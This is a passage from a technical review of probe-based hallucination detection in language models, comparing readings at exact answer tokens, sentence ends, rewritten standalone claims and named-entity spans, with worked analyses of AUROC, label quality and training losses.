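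Luo and colleagues identified the key tokens of each question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina". Then, in every layer up to the one the probe reads, they blocked information from those tokens by setting later positions' attention to them to zero. They called an answer question-anchored if this changed the probe's verdict and answer-anchored if it didn't. They ran this test on twelve models and four sets of questions.

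In the question-anchored group the probabilities changed substantially, while in the other group they hardly changed. The way the groups were formed guarantees some of this difference. But when Luo and colleagues removed the question and ran only the answer through the model, the two groups again behaved differently. Question-anchored answers were also correct more often and tended to involve better-known people and things. This suggests that the probe relies on the link between question and answer when the model knows the subject, and on properties of the answer itself when the subject is obscure.

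However, the experiment doesn't explain why the exact answer is the best place to read. The same two groups appeared when the probe was applied at the final token and at the token just before the answer. The state at that earlier token contains none of the answer, so a stable verdict there can't come from the answer's content. Some answers in the "answer-anchored" group may have scores that depend little on either source.

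### Probes that work on one task

A biography mixes dates, places, relationships and judgments, so a probe for long text would ideally work on all of them. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the other nine. Most results were above 0.5, but two details make them less impressive.

They report the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, so a probe that ranks answers backwards with an AUROC of 0.3 counts as 0.7. That is reasonable when looking for any shared signal, but someone using a detector on new text wouldn't know whether to reverse its scores. When they subtracted the result from using the lowest logit among the answer tokens, which needs no training, little was left. The probes did transfer between some similar tasks, such as trivia, HotpotQA and film roles, and between some tasks that call for common sense.

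Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several signals of truthfulness, each tied to a skill. In long text, a probe trained on answers to trivia questions might therefore work on names and dates but fail on a sentence that draws a conclusion from them. They leave open-ended tasks to future work and suggest probing the most meaningful entities in a summary, much as Obeso and colleagues later did in long answers.

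### Why the end of a sentence might work

Sentence ends are far easier to find than exact answers, and they exist in any prose. There is also reason to expect a useful signal there, because causal attention lets the activations at a full stop draw on every word of the sentence, including a correction or qualification near the end.

Probing the end of a statement is one of the older approaches in this research. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used datasets of true and false statements and found evidence that sufficiently large models represent truth linearly, so a linear probe can separate the true statements from the false. They also traced this information to certain hidden states. Orgad and colleagues list the study among those that probe the final token of text the model didn't write. Each statement in such datasets has a single label, so the probe doesn't have to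 identify which part is false.

The state at the end of a sentence may not encode every error in it, even though the model has access to the whole sentence by then. The model uses that state to predict how the next sentence begins, and training only rewards keeping information that helps predict later text. Measurements are needed to tell whether the state seven tokens after a birth year still shows if the year is correct.

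### Stopping after the first sentence

The best evidence for reading at the end of a sentence comes from short answers. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared a probe at the last generated token with one at the end of the first sentence, a method they call first-sentence truncation. A program cuts the answer at the first full stop that isn't part of an ellipsis, a decimal number, an initial, or an abbreviation such as "U.S." or "Dr." The probe, a small neural network, then reads the activations at the last remaining token.

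The method needs neither the correct answer nor a second model to find the reading position. Exact answer tokens can also be found without the correct answer, as Luo and colleagues did with GPT-4o, but this takes an extra model call for each response. Wang, Cao and colleagues go too far when they argue that exact answer tokens require the correct answer, which would make them useless in practice.

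They asked models to answer as briefly as possible and stopped them after 30 tokens. The table shows the AUROC at the two positions for two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. CoQA, SQuAD and PsiLoQA supply a passage with each question, while the other two datasets supply only the question.

| Questions | Llama: last token | Llama: end of first sentence | Mistral: last token | Mistral: end of first sentence |
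|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| SQuAD | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| HotpotQA | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| PsiLoQA | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The average rises from 0.725 to 0.875 for Llama but only from 0.853 to 0.869 for Mistral. Wang, Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models end their answers. Mistral usually stops soon after its first sentence, so the two positions are close together. Llama often continues until it reaches the length limit, and by then its text has often degenerated. When asked where in Missouri a radio station is, it names the Ozark Mountains and repeats this until it reaches the limit. When asked whether two film directors had the same nationality, it begins with "No" and ends with "So the answer is yes".

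For Llama, then, the gain mostly reflects how bad the last token was. Predictive entropy, which is calculated from the probabilities of sampled answers and not from hidden states, also improved on Llama's truncated answers, from an average of 0.582 to 0.764. The answer that begins with "No" and ends with "yes" also has no clear label. If the judge is given only the first sentence, truncation makes the labels cleaner as well as the hidden states.

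The two conditions also differ in layer, because Wang, Cao and colleagues choose it separately for each position, using a rule based on the number of dimensions needed to describe the hidden states. The comparison therefore changes both position and layer, although the average AUROC rose for both models with each of the seven layer-selection rules they tried.

### From short answers to long text

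First-sentence truncation doesn't work unchanged on a biography. The first sentence of the invented answer about Elsa Marenholt says only that she is a Norwegian botanist, so a probe at its full stop reads a state that the model computed before it wrote anything about 1964. Reading at the end of every sentence is the obvious extension, but the experiment on short answers doesn't test it. Lists would need another rule, because their items often lack a full stop.

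A second experiment by Wang, Cao and colleagues comes closer to text with several claims. They asked the models to summarize documents in one or two sentences of up to 130 tokens in total, and a probe at the last token predicted whether the summary was consistent with the document. The AUROC on the two datasets was 0.62 and 0.60 for Llama, and 0.78 and 0.76 for Mistral. All four results are below the same model's last-token average for questions. Part of the drop may come from the harder task or from labels that another model assigned. They didn't apply truncation here, so poor endings may have lowered Llama's scores again.

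A high AUROC over whole answers is weak evidence that a probe can locate an error. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* cites the AUROC of about 0.87 from the work on truncation and examines whether hidden states are as useful for labeling individual tokens. Its linear probes reached only 0.543 to 0.574 on the models' own outputs. On a subset of 450 answers from Llama-2-7B-chat, neither choosing the best layer nor combining all 32 raised the probes to the 0.747 reached by a detector that uses no hidden states. The paper didn't test sentence ends, and copied labels probably made the task harder.

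### Several claims before one full stop

Suppose every sentence makes four claims and each claim is false 10% of the time, independently of the others. The share of sentences with at least one false claim is:

1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344

So about 34% of sentences contain a false claim, although only 10% of claims are false. If a probe at the full stop identifies these sentences perfectly, and the detector applies the probe's result to all four claims in each sentence, the detector catches every false claim, but only 29% (0.1/0.344) of the claims it flags are false.

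This problem doesn't show in the AUROC over all claims. Every false claim gets the high score. A true claim also gets it if at least one of the three other claims in its sentence is false, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. A false claim therefore ties with 27% of true claims and outscores the rest. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.73 + 0.27/2, or about 0.86. That looks good, but the detector can't distinguish between claims in the same sentence, so an AUROC calculated only from pairs within a sentence would be 0.5.

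A high score at the full stop doesn't show which claim in the sentence is wrong, though a low score would indicate that all of them are correct. This is because each sentence has only one score and one label, and the hidden state may contain more information than that. Given suitable labels, separate probes for places, dates and people could be trained and applied to the hidden state at the same full stop. But two dates in one sentence would still share a score.

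Errors in real text seem to cluster, perhaps because whole passages concern things the model knows little about. The ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues checked had 4.4 facts per sentence, and about 28% of the facts were unsupported. If errors were independent, roughly three quarters of the sentences would mix supported and unsupported facts, but the annotators found such a mix in only 40%. The more errors cluster, the more accurate it is to give every claim the verdict of its sentence, though this still can't separate supported from unsupported claims in the mixed sentences.

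A sentence-end probe can still save work as a first filter. Suppose a probe catches 60% of the false sentences and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. Given 1,000 of the four-claim sentences above, it would flag about 272, which contain 1,088 of the 4,000 claims. If the probe is equally likely to catch a false sentence however many errors the sentence has, a fact-checker who read only the flagged sentences would check 27% of the claims and find 60% of the false ones (240 of 400).

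Sentence labels also favour a probe that only tracks length. If each claim independently has a 10% chance of being false, a sentence with one claim is false 10% of the time and a sentence with eight claims is false 57% of the time. In a test set with equal numbers of each, ranking sentences by their number of claims gives an AUROC of 0.76 without using any information about whether the claims are true. The state at a full stop could easily reflect how much text came before it, so a sentence-end probe should have to beat this baseline.

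A brief search found no published experiment that reads activations at the ends of sentences in long answers and checks them against separate labels for each claim, although one may exist. Such an experiment would need to compare readings at the full stop with readings at each claim's tokens, using the same answers and model. It should also report how often the probe identifies the false claim in sentences that contain both true and false claims, because giving every claim the full stop's score can do no better than chance there.

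## Reading a rewritten claim at its first, second-last and last token

Han and colleagues build a detector that rewrites each claim as its own sentence, so claims no longer share a full stop. They compare probe results at the first, second-last and last tokens of the rewritten claim. The comparison is useful, but the result for the first token is easy to misinterpret.

### From an answer to a score for each claim

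The method has six steps:

1. A language model writes an answer of up to 512 tokens.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, splits the answer into atomic claims.
3. GPT-4o-mini rewrites each claim to make sense alone, for example by replacing pronouns with names. It also removes irrelevant claims.
4. The model under study processes the rewritten claim, and a program saves the hidden state at one token.
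5. Logistic regression or XGBoost converts that state into a probability that the claim is true.
6. The program assigns the score to the span of the original answer that the claim came from. If two spans overlap, the shared tokens go to the first claim.

The last step can put a score on the wrong words. Suppose the three claims about Elsa Marenholt's birthplace, birth year and teacher come from tokens 1–5, 1–8 and 1–14 of the original sentence. If GPT-4o-mini lists the claims in that order, tokens 1–5 are correctly assigned to the birthplace, 6–8 to the year and 9–14 to the teacher. But if it lists the year first, tokens 1–8 are all assigned to the year claim, which is false, and "Bergen" receives that claim's score. This doesn't affect the AUROCs that Han and colleagues report, because they calculate them over claims rather than answer tokens.

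For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe was trained on 3,374 claims about 50 topics from LongFact and tested on 1,732 claims from biographies of 30 people. In most experiments, the probe receives the states of five neighbouring layers at the chosen token, joined into one list. For this model, the list has 20,480 numbers, far more than the number of training claims, so the penalty that pushes most of the probe's weights to zero is important.

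### The three positions

The table shows the validation AUROC at each position for Llama-3.1-8B. The middle column gives the corresponding token in a rewritten claim about Marenholt.

| Reading position | "Elsa Marenholt was born in 1964." | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First token | "Elsa" | 0.551 |
| Second-last token | "64" | 0.771 |
| Last token | "." | 0.797 |

Token position affects the score much more than the type of probe does. At the last token, Han and colleagues tried logistic regression and XGBoost, each with one layer and with five layers, and all four combinations scored between 0.79 and 0.80.

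These results come from cross-validation, which trains the probe on two thirds of the claims and scores it on the remaining third, in rotation. Han and colleagues pooled the claims from all topics before splitting them. With about 67 claims per topic, nearly every topic appears in both the training and scoring sets, so a probe can score higher by learning which topics the model often gets wrong. The comparison of positions uses only LongFact claims, so it doesn't show whether the positions would rank the same way on biographies.

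### Why the first token does so badly

As Han and colleagues describe the algorithm, the model receives only the claim, so its state at the first token depends only on that token. "Elsa Marenholt was born in 1964." and "Elsa Marenholt was born in Bergen." both start with "Elsa", so their first states are identical, and no probe at that position could distinguish the false claim from the true one.

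A probe could still do slightly better than guessing, because the first word often reveals the topic. Suppose half the claims are about a topic where 25% are false, and the other half are about a topic where 35% are false. A probe that only recognises the topic would reach an AUROC of 0.56, close to the 0.551 that Han and colleagues found.

The paper doesn't specify whether "first token" means the first word of the claim or a special marker that many models place at the start of a text. A marker with nothing before it would have the same state for every claim, giving an AUROC of exactly 0.5, so the AUROC of 0.551 suggests that the first token isn't such a marker. An appendix calls the three positions "output tokens", so it is unclear whether other text comes before the claim. A fixed instruction before every claim would make little difference, since the state at the first token would still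 vary only with that token.

The first token of a name or date in a running answer is very different from the first token of a rewritten claim, because the model's state there also draws on the user's request and all the earlier text. At "19" in the original biography, that context may indicate how much the model knows about Marenholt.

Orgad and colleagues' probes at the end of the question showed that a state can be informative before the answer begins if it has enough context. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), an earlier paper that shares four authors with Han and colleagues' work, also reads the last token before the model starts writing. Its probes predicted semantic entropy from that token for both short and long answers. Semantic entropy is how much the meaning varies between several answers sampled for the same prompt. It measures uncertainty rather than falsehood, so the results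 can't be compared with the AUROC of 0.551. But both experiments suggest that the first token of a rewritten claim does badly because it lacks context, and not simply because it comes early.

### The last word and the full stop

Of the total 0.246 rise in AUROC, 0.220 occurs by the second-last token. In a claim like the one about Marenholt, this token completes the detail that needs checking, and the full stop after it only marks the end of the sentence.

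Han and colleagues give two reasons why reading activations at the end of a claim works well. First, GPT-4o-mini writes claims in a standard format, always ending in punctuation, so the probe doesn't have to handle different formats. Second, a model must encode its confidence in a claim before finishing it.

A detail in *The Geometry of Truth* supports the first explanation. Marks and Tegmark plotted hidden states from true and false statements along the directions in which they varied most. At the full stop, true and false statements separated clearly. At the last word, the main directions sometimes reflected the word itself, so statements ending in "China" formed a cluster whether or not they were true. A trained probe can learn to ignore such variation, but this takes data, which may explain why the second-last token does slightly worse.

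Experimental evidence also suggests that models gather information at the end of a clause or sentence. Marks and Tegmark gave Llama-2-13B two statements labelled as true or false, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced one hidden state at a time with the matching state from a run in which the city was Toronto, and measured how far this moved the model's prediction towards "TRUE". Replacing states had a large effect in three places: at the city's name, at the last word and full stop of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the states at the end of the statement represent whether it is true.

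*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports a similar effect at commas. In phrases such as "John hates parties," the researchers replaced activations with those from a version with the opposite sentiment and measured the change in the model's preference between possible next words. Replacing only the activations at the commas reduced this preference by 37%, almost as much as replacing those at the words before them (38%). *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) reports that in GPT-2 and a DeepSeek model, the influence of the first sentence's activations falls sharply around the layer where the influence of its full stop peaks. It proposes that information moves from the sentence to the full stop in the early layers.

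This shows that some models store information about a sentence at its end, but not that all models must. Attention lets later tokens read the earlier words directly, so a model can use a fact without first copying it to the full stop. Marks and Tegmark found that the largest Llama-2 model gathered information at punctuation less consistently than the smaller ones. Their prompt also included examples of judging statements, which may have encouraged the model to represent truth at the end of each statement. As Han and colleagues describe the algorithm, no such examples came before their claims.

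Having the whole claim available explains most of the rise from 0.551 to 0.771, but the second-last and last tokens both have that advantage. The remaining 0.026 between them might come from the uniform punctuation or from the extra information that the claim is complete. After "born in New York", for instance, the claim could continue with "City" or "State", and the full stop rules out both. An experimenter could separate these effects by ending every claim with the same neutral word before the full stop. If the uniform format explains the difference, a probe at that word should do about as well as one at the full stop.

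#### An argument against relying on the last token

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object to the assumption that a model carries information about truth all the way to the last token. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia.", they expect the information to appear at "Latvia", because nothing before that word makes the statement true or false. They propose a multiple-instance learning probe that examines every token and learns which ones are informative. During training, only tokens from the decisive part of the statement can count as informative.

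In Han and colleagues' comparison, the full stop did better than the token before it, which doesn't support the objection that the information fades by the full stop. But the two tokens are adjacent, and the detail to check might come earlier. In "Elsa Marenholt won the medal twice during her career.", it might be "twice", at least four tokens before the end. Grouping claims by the distance between the decisive word and the full stop would test the objection better.

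### From varied topics to biographies and back

The validation results use topics the probes were trained on, but Han and colleagues also tested the probes on a different kind of text. The table shows how well probes on Llama-3.1-8B did on both sets.

| Training claims | Validation | Test on the other set |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.80 | 0.75 on biographies |
| Biographies | 0.86 | 0.71 on LongFact |

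The probe trained on biographies scores higher than the one trained on LongFact when each is tested on its own kind of text, but its AUROC falls by 0.15 on the other kind, compared with 0.05 for the LongFact probe. LongFact's more varied topics may produce a more general probe, but the training sets also differ in size and labelling. The biographies supply only about half as many claims, and those claims are checked against Wikipedia, while LongFact claims are checked by web search. The biography probe's result on the other kind of text may even be slightly too high, because it comes from layer 14, while the validation result comes from layer 26, which is the layer someone would have picked from the validation results.

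A high score on biographies can also come largely from detecting whether a person is obscure. If a test set contained equal numbers of ChatGPT's claims about Min and colleagues' most common and rarest subjects (80% and 16% supported), a probe that only detected which group the person belonged to would have an AUROC of 0.82. It would give every claim about a person the same score, so it couldn't find the wrong date in an otherwise correct biography. Rewriting makes this shortcut easier because it puts the person's name into every claim.

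Some of the 0.75 AUROC on biographies could come from the same source, because hidden states may reflect how familiar a name is, even though the 30 people are new to the probe. Calculating AUROC separately for each person would remove this advantage. The result is also more uncertain than it would be with 1,732 independent claims, because claims about the same person tend to be right or wrong together.

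Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out a related problem with probes that have only two classes. Their dataset includes statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate," about which a model can have no information. A probe trained on true and false statements must still classify these as one or the other. Models also lack information about many claims in biographies of little-known people, so a low probability of truth may reflect only that lack.

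Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, tested transfer between more kinds of claims. They trained detectors on claims made from short questions and answers, then tested them on nine datasets, two of which contain claims from long answers. The model read each claim alone, inside a fixed template with the instruction "Generate true statement". On new claims of the type used in training, a probe that read one token's activations in Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.886, and a probe that took a weighted average over all tokens scored 0.888. On claims from long answers about obscure subjects, the one-token probe scored 0.676 and the averaging probe scored 0.721.

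Differences in layers and training may explain part of that gap. But Vazhentsev and colleagues also tested their own detector, which also averages over tokens, using only the layer the one-token probe uses. Its mean score over the nine datasets was 0.744, compared with 0.702 for the one-token probe, though it did slightly worse on the familiar type of claim, at 0.872. So a single token that works well in validation may still be a poor choice for other text.

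### When another model wrote the claim

A probe that reads standalone claims can check text from any model, including closed models whose hidden states are unavailable. Han and colleagues first tested this within the Llama family. On claims written by Llama-3.1-405B, a probe on that model's own states scored 0.758. Probes on the smaller 70B and 8B models, trained on claims from those models, scored 0.773 and 0.767.

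The model that wrote the text has no advantage in this setup, where it processes the claim afresh, just as the other models do. The differences are also small enough to be due to chance, and the 405B probe used three layers at a time instead of five to save memory.

The probes score lower on claims from closed models. On claims from GPT-4o-mini, they scored between 0.62 and 0.71, and scored higher when a larger model processed the claims. The next table shows their results on the claims that people labelled for Min and colleagues.

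| Model reading the claims | InstructGPT's claims | ChatGPT's claims | PerplexityAI's claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.692 | 0.689 | 0.623 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.732 | 0.698 | 0.628 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.701 | 0.650 | 0.605 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.612 | 0.604 | 0.551 |

Larger models no longer do better here. The 8B model outperforms the 70B on claims from all three systems, and the 3B outperforms it on two. PerplexityAI's claims are the hardest for every model, perhaps because that system searches the web. Its mistakes can come from a bad source or a misread page, and may have little to do with how uncertain a Llama model is about the claims. Min and colleagues' pipeline also doesn't rewrite facts to stand alone, so if Han and colleagues used these claims as published, some would lack the standard format their probes were trained on.

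Han and colleagues conclude that language models represent factuality in a fairly universal way. Their experiments support a narrower claim, because each probe is tested on the same model it was trained on and only the source of the text changes. A universal representation would be better supported if a probe trained on one model's states worked on another's after a simple conversion. The weak results with Gemma also show that which model processes the text matters, although Gemma's probe was trained on only 1,508 claims, compared with 3,374 for the 8B Llama's.

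The probe's scores can be useful even when they are far from perfect. In Llama-3.1-8B's biographies, 54% of the claims were true, and discarding the lowest-scoring claims steadily raised that share. With the 3B model, where 34% were true, discarding claims by score did no better than discarding them at random until more than 70% had been rejected. Han and colleagues describe this as calibration, but filtering in this way only requires scores that tend to rank true claims above false ones. Calibration would require about 80% of the claims with a score of 0.8 to be true.

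### What rewriting removes

Rewriting separates a claim from everything that came before it, and some of that context would help a detector. If the user supplied a document and asked for a summary, a claim can be true in general but contradict the document, and a model that reads only the claim cannot detect this. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their method also ignores links between claims, such as when a wrong employer makes a later job title wrong too.

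The probe also has no access to the states that the original model computed while writing the answer, including any traces of uncertainty between 1962 and 1964. When the same model reads "Elsa Marenholt was born in 1964.", it again calculates probabilities for what follows "19", so some of the uncertainty may reappear. But the probabilities can change without the prompt and earlier sentences, which influenced the original choice. This matters most when the prompt contained good information about the person but the model wrote something else.

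One advantage of losing the context is that a standalone claim contains no direct sign of its position in the answer, so a probe can't simply learn to rate late claims as less likely to be true.

Some claims also don't make sense outside their original text. Vazhentsev and colleagues used a language model to filter out such claims, for example "He rose to international fame." This removed 21% of all claims, and 55% of those in one of the two sets from long answers. The filter even removed "The album *Play* came out in 1999." because it doesn't name the artist. Rewriting might have made many of these claims usable, but a detector that filters them out leaves a large part of the text unchecked.

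### What rewriting adds

The uniform format is the most useful addition. Every claim is a short sentence with a named subject, one fact and punctuation at the end, which removes the need to search running prose for the exact answer tokens. It probably also helps with transfer between writers, because GPT-4o-mini replaces some of each model's style with its own.

The auxiliary model can also change what a claim means. If the original answer gives Elsa Marenholt's birth year as 1964 and the auxiliary model corrects the year by writing "Elsa Marenholt was born in 1962.", the label will be true and the probe's score may well be high. Both will be right about the rewritten claim, but the original answer will still be wrong. Because the label and the hidden state belong to the same rewritten sentence, such a mistake doesn't lower the AUROC. It can be found only by comparing the claim with the original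 text. Vague opinions also cause trouble, and filtering out subjective claims generally improved Han and colleagues' results.

They report that their probe uses up to 100 times less computation than methods that compare many sampled answers, because it needs only one pass through the model per claim. Like the other methods compared, it still requires splitting the text into claims and rewriting them. Checking LongFact claims by web search cost them about $6.60 per 1,000 claims, two thirds of it for the searches, so a probe saves money mostly by avoiding the searches.

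Once a claim can stand alone, a simpler method is to ask a model whether it is true. Vazhentsev and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B, giving it ten worked examples and asking it to explain its verdict briefly. On the two sets of claims from long answers, this scored 0.728 and 0.738, compared with 0.664 and 0.735 for their best probe, which had trained only on claims from short answers. In their timing test on another model of similar size, asking took about 250 milliseconds per claim, compared with 56 for the probe. A probe on rewritten claims should therefore score at least as well as asking, or be fast enough to justify a lower score.

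Han and colleagues don't compare rewritten claims with the same claims read in the original answer, so we can't tell from their results which source of hidden states is better. A fair test would keep the model, claims and labels the same and change only the input. A third option would be to give the model the original answer followed by the rewritten claim, which would restore the context and keep the uniform ending. But the claim would then repeat something the model had just read, so the state at its full stop might reflect whether the claim agrees with the answer rather than whether it is true.

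## Reading every token of a named entity and keeping the highest score

A detector that reads an answer as the model wrote it keeps the context that rewriting removes, but it has to pick out the words to judge from running text. Obeso and colleagues judge entities, meaning names, places, organisations, dates, quantities and citations. Their probe scores every token of an entity and uses the highest score for the whole entity.

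Obeso and colleagues choose entities over claims for two reasons. An entity is a run of consecutive tokens, so a verdict on it applies to particular tokens without any rewriting. It is also complete once the model writes its last token, whereas a claim may not be complete until the end of the sentence. They accept that checking only entities misses some errors, but argue that a false claim typically contains a fabricated or misused entity.

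### Where the entity framing comes from

The idea of judging entities comes from Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *HalluEntity*, a dataset of 157 biographies that ChatGPT wrote for Min and colleagues' experiments. Min and colleagues' annotators had judged atomic facts, so Yeh and colleagues had GPT-4o transfer those verdicts to the words of the biographies. Its instructions amount to a label map:

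1. If two facts share a structure, such as "He was born on March 9, 1941" and "He was born in Ramos Mejia", each verdict goes to the part that differs, here the date or the place.
2. Words that the facts have in common, such as "was born", count as true, and so do neutral words such as "in".
3. If no other fact has the same structure, the verdict goes to the most informative part of the fact.

Facts that the annotators had marked irrelevant count as false. Yeh and colleagues then checked and corrected GPT-4o's output by hand, partly because some facts that Wikipedia didn't support were true.

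The result is 18,785 entities, 15% of them false. But "entity" here includes commas and words such as "is" and "in", and nearly all of these count as true, which makes the AUROC easy to raise. Yeh and colleagues tested five scores based on token probabilities, with Llama-3-8B reading ChatGPT's text, and averaged the token scores within each entity. Entropy reached an AUROC of only 0.57, and the best method, Focus, reached 0.78. Focus gives a score of zero to every word outside a set of keywords, which puts most function words at the bottom of the ranking. It wrongly flagged many correct named entities, so part of its lead comes from separating words that could be false from words that could not.

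Yeh and colleagues also explain why correct names can look uncertain. After "appearing in films such as", an actress's films could come in any order, so the model spreads its probability over several correct titles and the entropy is high. Changing the model that reads the text doesn't help much. In an earlier version of the paper, *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (2025), Focus scored between 0.744 and 0.785 with all 17 models tested. Yeh and colleagues recommend looking beyond token probabilities to the model's internal states, which Obeso and colleagues' probe reads.

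### Labels from a model that searches the web

A dataset of 157 biographies is too small and too narrow to train a general probe, so Obeso and colleagues wrote LongFact++, a set of prompts ten times as large as LongFact. Most of the prompts are questions about 1,000 narrow topics, 20 per topic. The rest ask for biographies, texts with references, and the facts of landmark American court cases. Every prompt ends by asking for as many specific details as possible, so the answers contain many entities and probably many errors.

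Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model with access to web search, then receives the prompt and the whole answer. It lists the entities, copies each one word for word, and labels it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". To count as "Supported", an entity has to be real and also correct in its sentence. Marenholt wasn't born in 1964, so that year should get "Not Supported" even though it is a real year.

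Spans that don't appear word for word in the answer have to be discarded, because Claude sometimes invents the text it is supposed to be checking. For example, it could flag the size of Accel Partners' investment in Facebook when the answer never mentioned Accel Partners. Exact matching ensures that the words are in the answer, but it can't show whether their label is right.

For training and testing, Obeso and colleagues count "Insufficient Information" as false. They prompt Claude to use this label for very specific or obscure details that it can't confirm. If Claude found no page about Marenholt's teacher, the correct name "Karl Lindqvist" would get a label of 1. A probe trained on such labels learns to predict a mixture of whether a detail is false and whether it is hard to confirm, though a reader might welcome a warning about either.

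### How accurate the labels are

A human annotator searched the web for 50 randomly chosen entities and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. Because the sample is small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. The annotator also checked only entities that Claude had extracted, so the check can't reveal errors that Claude overlooked.

In a second test, Obeso and colleagues had a language model rephrase Wikipedia passages as dialogue and then insert mistakes at known places, such as wrong dates and misattributed quotes. Claude caught 729 of the 904 errors inserted in 100 passages (80.6%). It also flagged 15.8% of the entities it extracted from unaltered text.

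Claude labelled every extracted span that overlapped an inserted error as false. It missed the other 175 errors because it never extracted them. Their tokens count as background, so the probe learns from these errors as if they were true. The tests also leave these errors out, because the AUROC covers only extracted entities. A recall of 70% in these experiments therefore means 70% of the entities that Claude labelled false, and the share of all errors could be lower.

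The false flags may matter more. Suppose Claude extracts 1,000 entities, of which 250 are actually false. At a rate of 15.8%, it also labels about 118 of the 750 true ones false, so roughly a third of the "false" labels are wrong. A perfect detector, which gives 1 to every real error and 0 to everything else, would score those 118 entities the same as the ones labelled true, so its AUROC would be only 0.84. If 400 of the 1,000 entities were actually false, its AUROC would be 0.90.

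The best probes reach about 0.90 on long answers, which roughly matches or exceeds what a perfect detector would score in this example. Claude might wrongly flag fewer entities in ordinary answers than it did in this test, although Obeso and colleagues suspect the opposite, since facts from Wikipedia are easy to verify. False entities might also be very common in the test answers, or the probes might have learned to predict some of Claude's mistakes, for example by scoring every obscure detail highly. Human labels for a few thousand entities would show which of these explanations is right.

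Using the stronger Claude Opus 4 instead of Claude Sonnet 4 to label 224 answers raised the AUROC slightly, from 0.910 to 0.923 for a probe on Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.933 to 0.941 for one on Llama-3.3-70B. This suggests the labels don't depend much on which of the two models assigns them. However, if both models followed the same instruction about obscure details, any bias it causes would affect both sets of labels.

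### Entities that are really relations

Most of Claude's spans are short (median 5 tokens, 90th percentile 13). Dates, people and organisations are the most common types, and the probes do about equally well on all types with enough examples to test.

The longest spans are often not entities in the usual sense. One is "never ratified by the U.S. Senate due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson". The Senate and the senator both exist, so if the statement is false, the error is in how it relates them. In such cases Claude marks the whole phrase, despite the instruction to copy only the entity, because no smaller part is wrong by itself.

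Copying the label then marks two real names as false. Only the state at "Jackson" can reflect the whole phrase. Keeping the highest score suits these spans because one informative token is enough, but a long span is more likely to contain a stray high score.

Claude chooses the span boundaries, which determine how much of a false relation gets labeled. Another of the long spans is "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". If the scientist was never a member, Claude could mark the whole phrase, just the academy or just the year. Each choice puts the label 1 on different tokens, and the same sentence could add one false entity to the test or several. Obeso and colleagues call false relations a limitation of their method and say that it also doesn't target faulty reasoning or contradictions of a supplied document.

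### The loss, term by term

Copied labels cause trouble even in short spans, so Obeso and colleagues add a term to the training loss that needs only one token in a false span to score highly:

loss = (1 − ω) · Σᵢ wᵢ · CE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω · Σₛ CE(yₛ, max pᵢ for i in s)

CE is the cross-entropy loss from the start of the report, and pᵢ is the probe's score at token i. The left sum runs over all tokens. The copied label yᵢ is 1 inside a false span and 0 everywhere else, and the weight wᵢ is 10 inside any span, true or false, and 1 outside. The right sum runs over spans and compares each span's label with the highest score inside it. The number ω sets the balance between the two sums and moves from 0 to 1 during training.

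Their example "born in 2002" might be split into the tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02", with only the last one wrong. Another answer about the same person might be identical until that last token and correctly say "born in 2003". As in the paired answers about the capital of France, any probe must give the shared tokens the same scores in both answers. The table compares a useful probe with one that gives every token 0.5.

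| | born | in | 20 | 02 (false) | 03 (true) | Token loss | Span-maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful probe | .05 | .05 | .10 | .80 | .10 | 88.3 | 0.33 |
| Uninformative probe | .50 | .50 | .50 | .50 | .50 | 55.5 | 1.39 |

The losses are totals for the two spans, and the token loss includes the weight of 10. The useful probe gives the three shared tokens low scores. This greatly increases its token loss in the false span, where their copied label is 1, so its total token loss is higher than the uninformative probe's. Its span-maximum loss depends only on its scores of .80 in the false span and .10 in the true one, and is lower than the uninformative probe's.

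A probe trained on copied labels can still learn about the last token. It minimizes the token loss by giving 1 at "02", 0 at "03" and 0.5 at the three tokens the two years share. But the correct year then has a span maximum of 0.5, so any threshold below 0.5 would flag it. The span-maximum loss removes this problem by pushing down every high score in a true span.

The span-maximum loss alone would train the probe poorly at first, because it corrects only the highest-scoring token in each span, and before the probe has learned anything, which token that is depends more or less on chance. The token loss trains the probe on every token from the start, so Obeso and colleagues begin with it and gradually shift to the span-maximum loss. Once ω reaches 1, the token loss and the labels of background tokens no longer affect training. Errors that Claude failed to extract therefore affect the probe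 only through what it learned earlier.

The two sums also differ greatly in size. As written, the formula gives the useful probe in the table the lower loss only once ω exceeds 0.97. Averaging the terms within each sum before adding the two would lower that threshold. Obeso and colleagues report no experiment without the span-maximum loss, so it is unclear how much of their result depends on it.

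### What the probes detect

Obeso and colleagues trained two kinds of detector. One is a linear probe, which leaves the language model unchanged. The other adds LoRA adapters, small sets of trainable weights inside the model's layers, and trains them together with the probe so that the hidden states become easier to read. For the two Llama models in the table, the training text was about 25,000 mostly long answers from five models.

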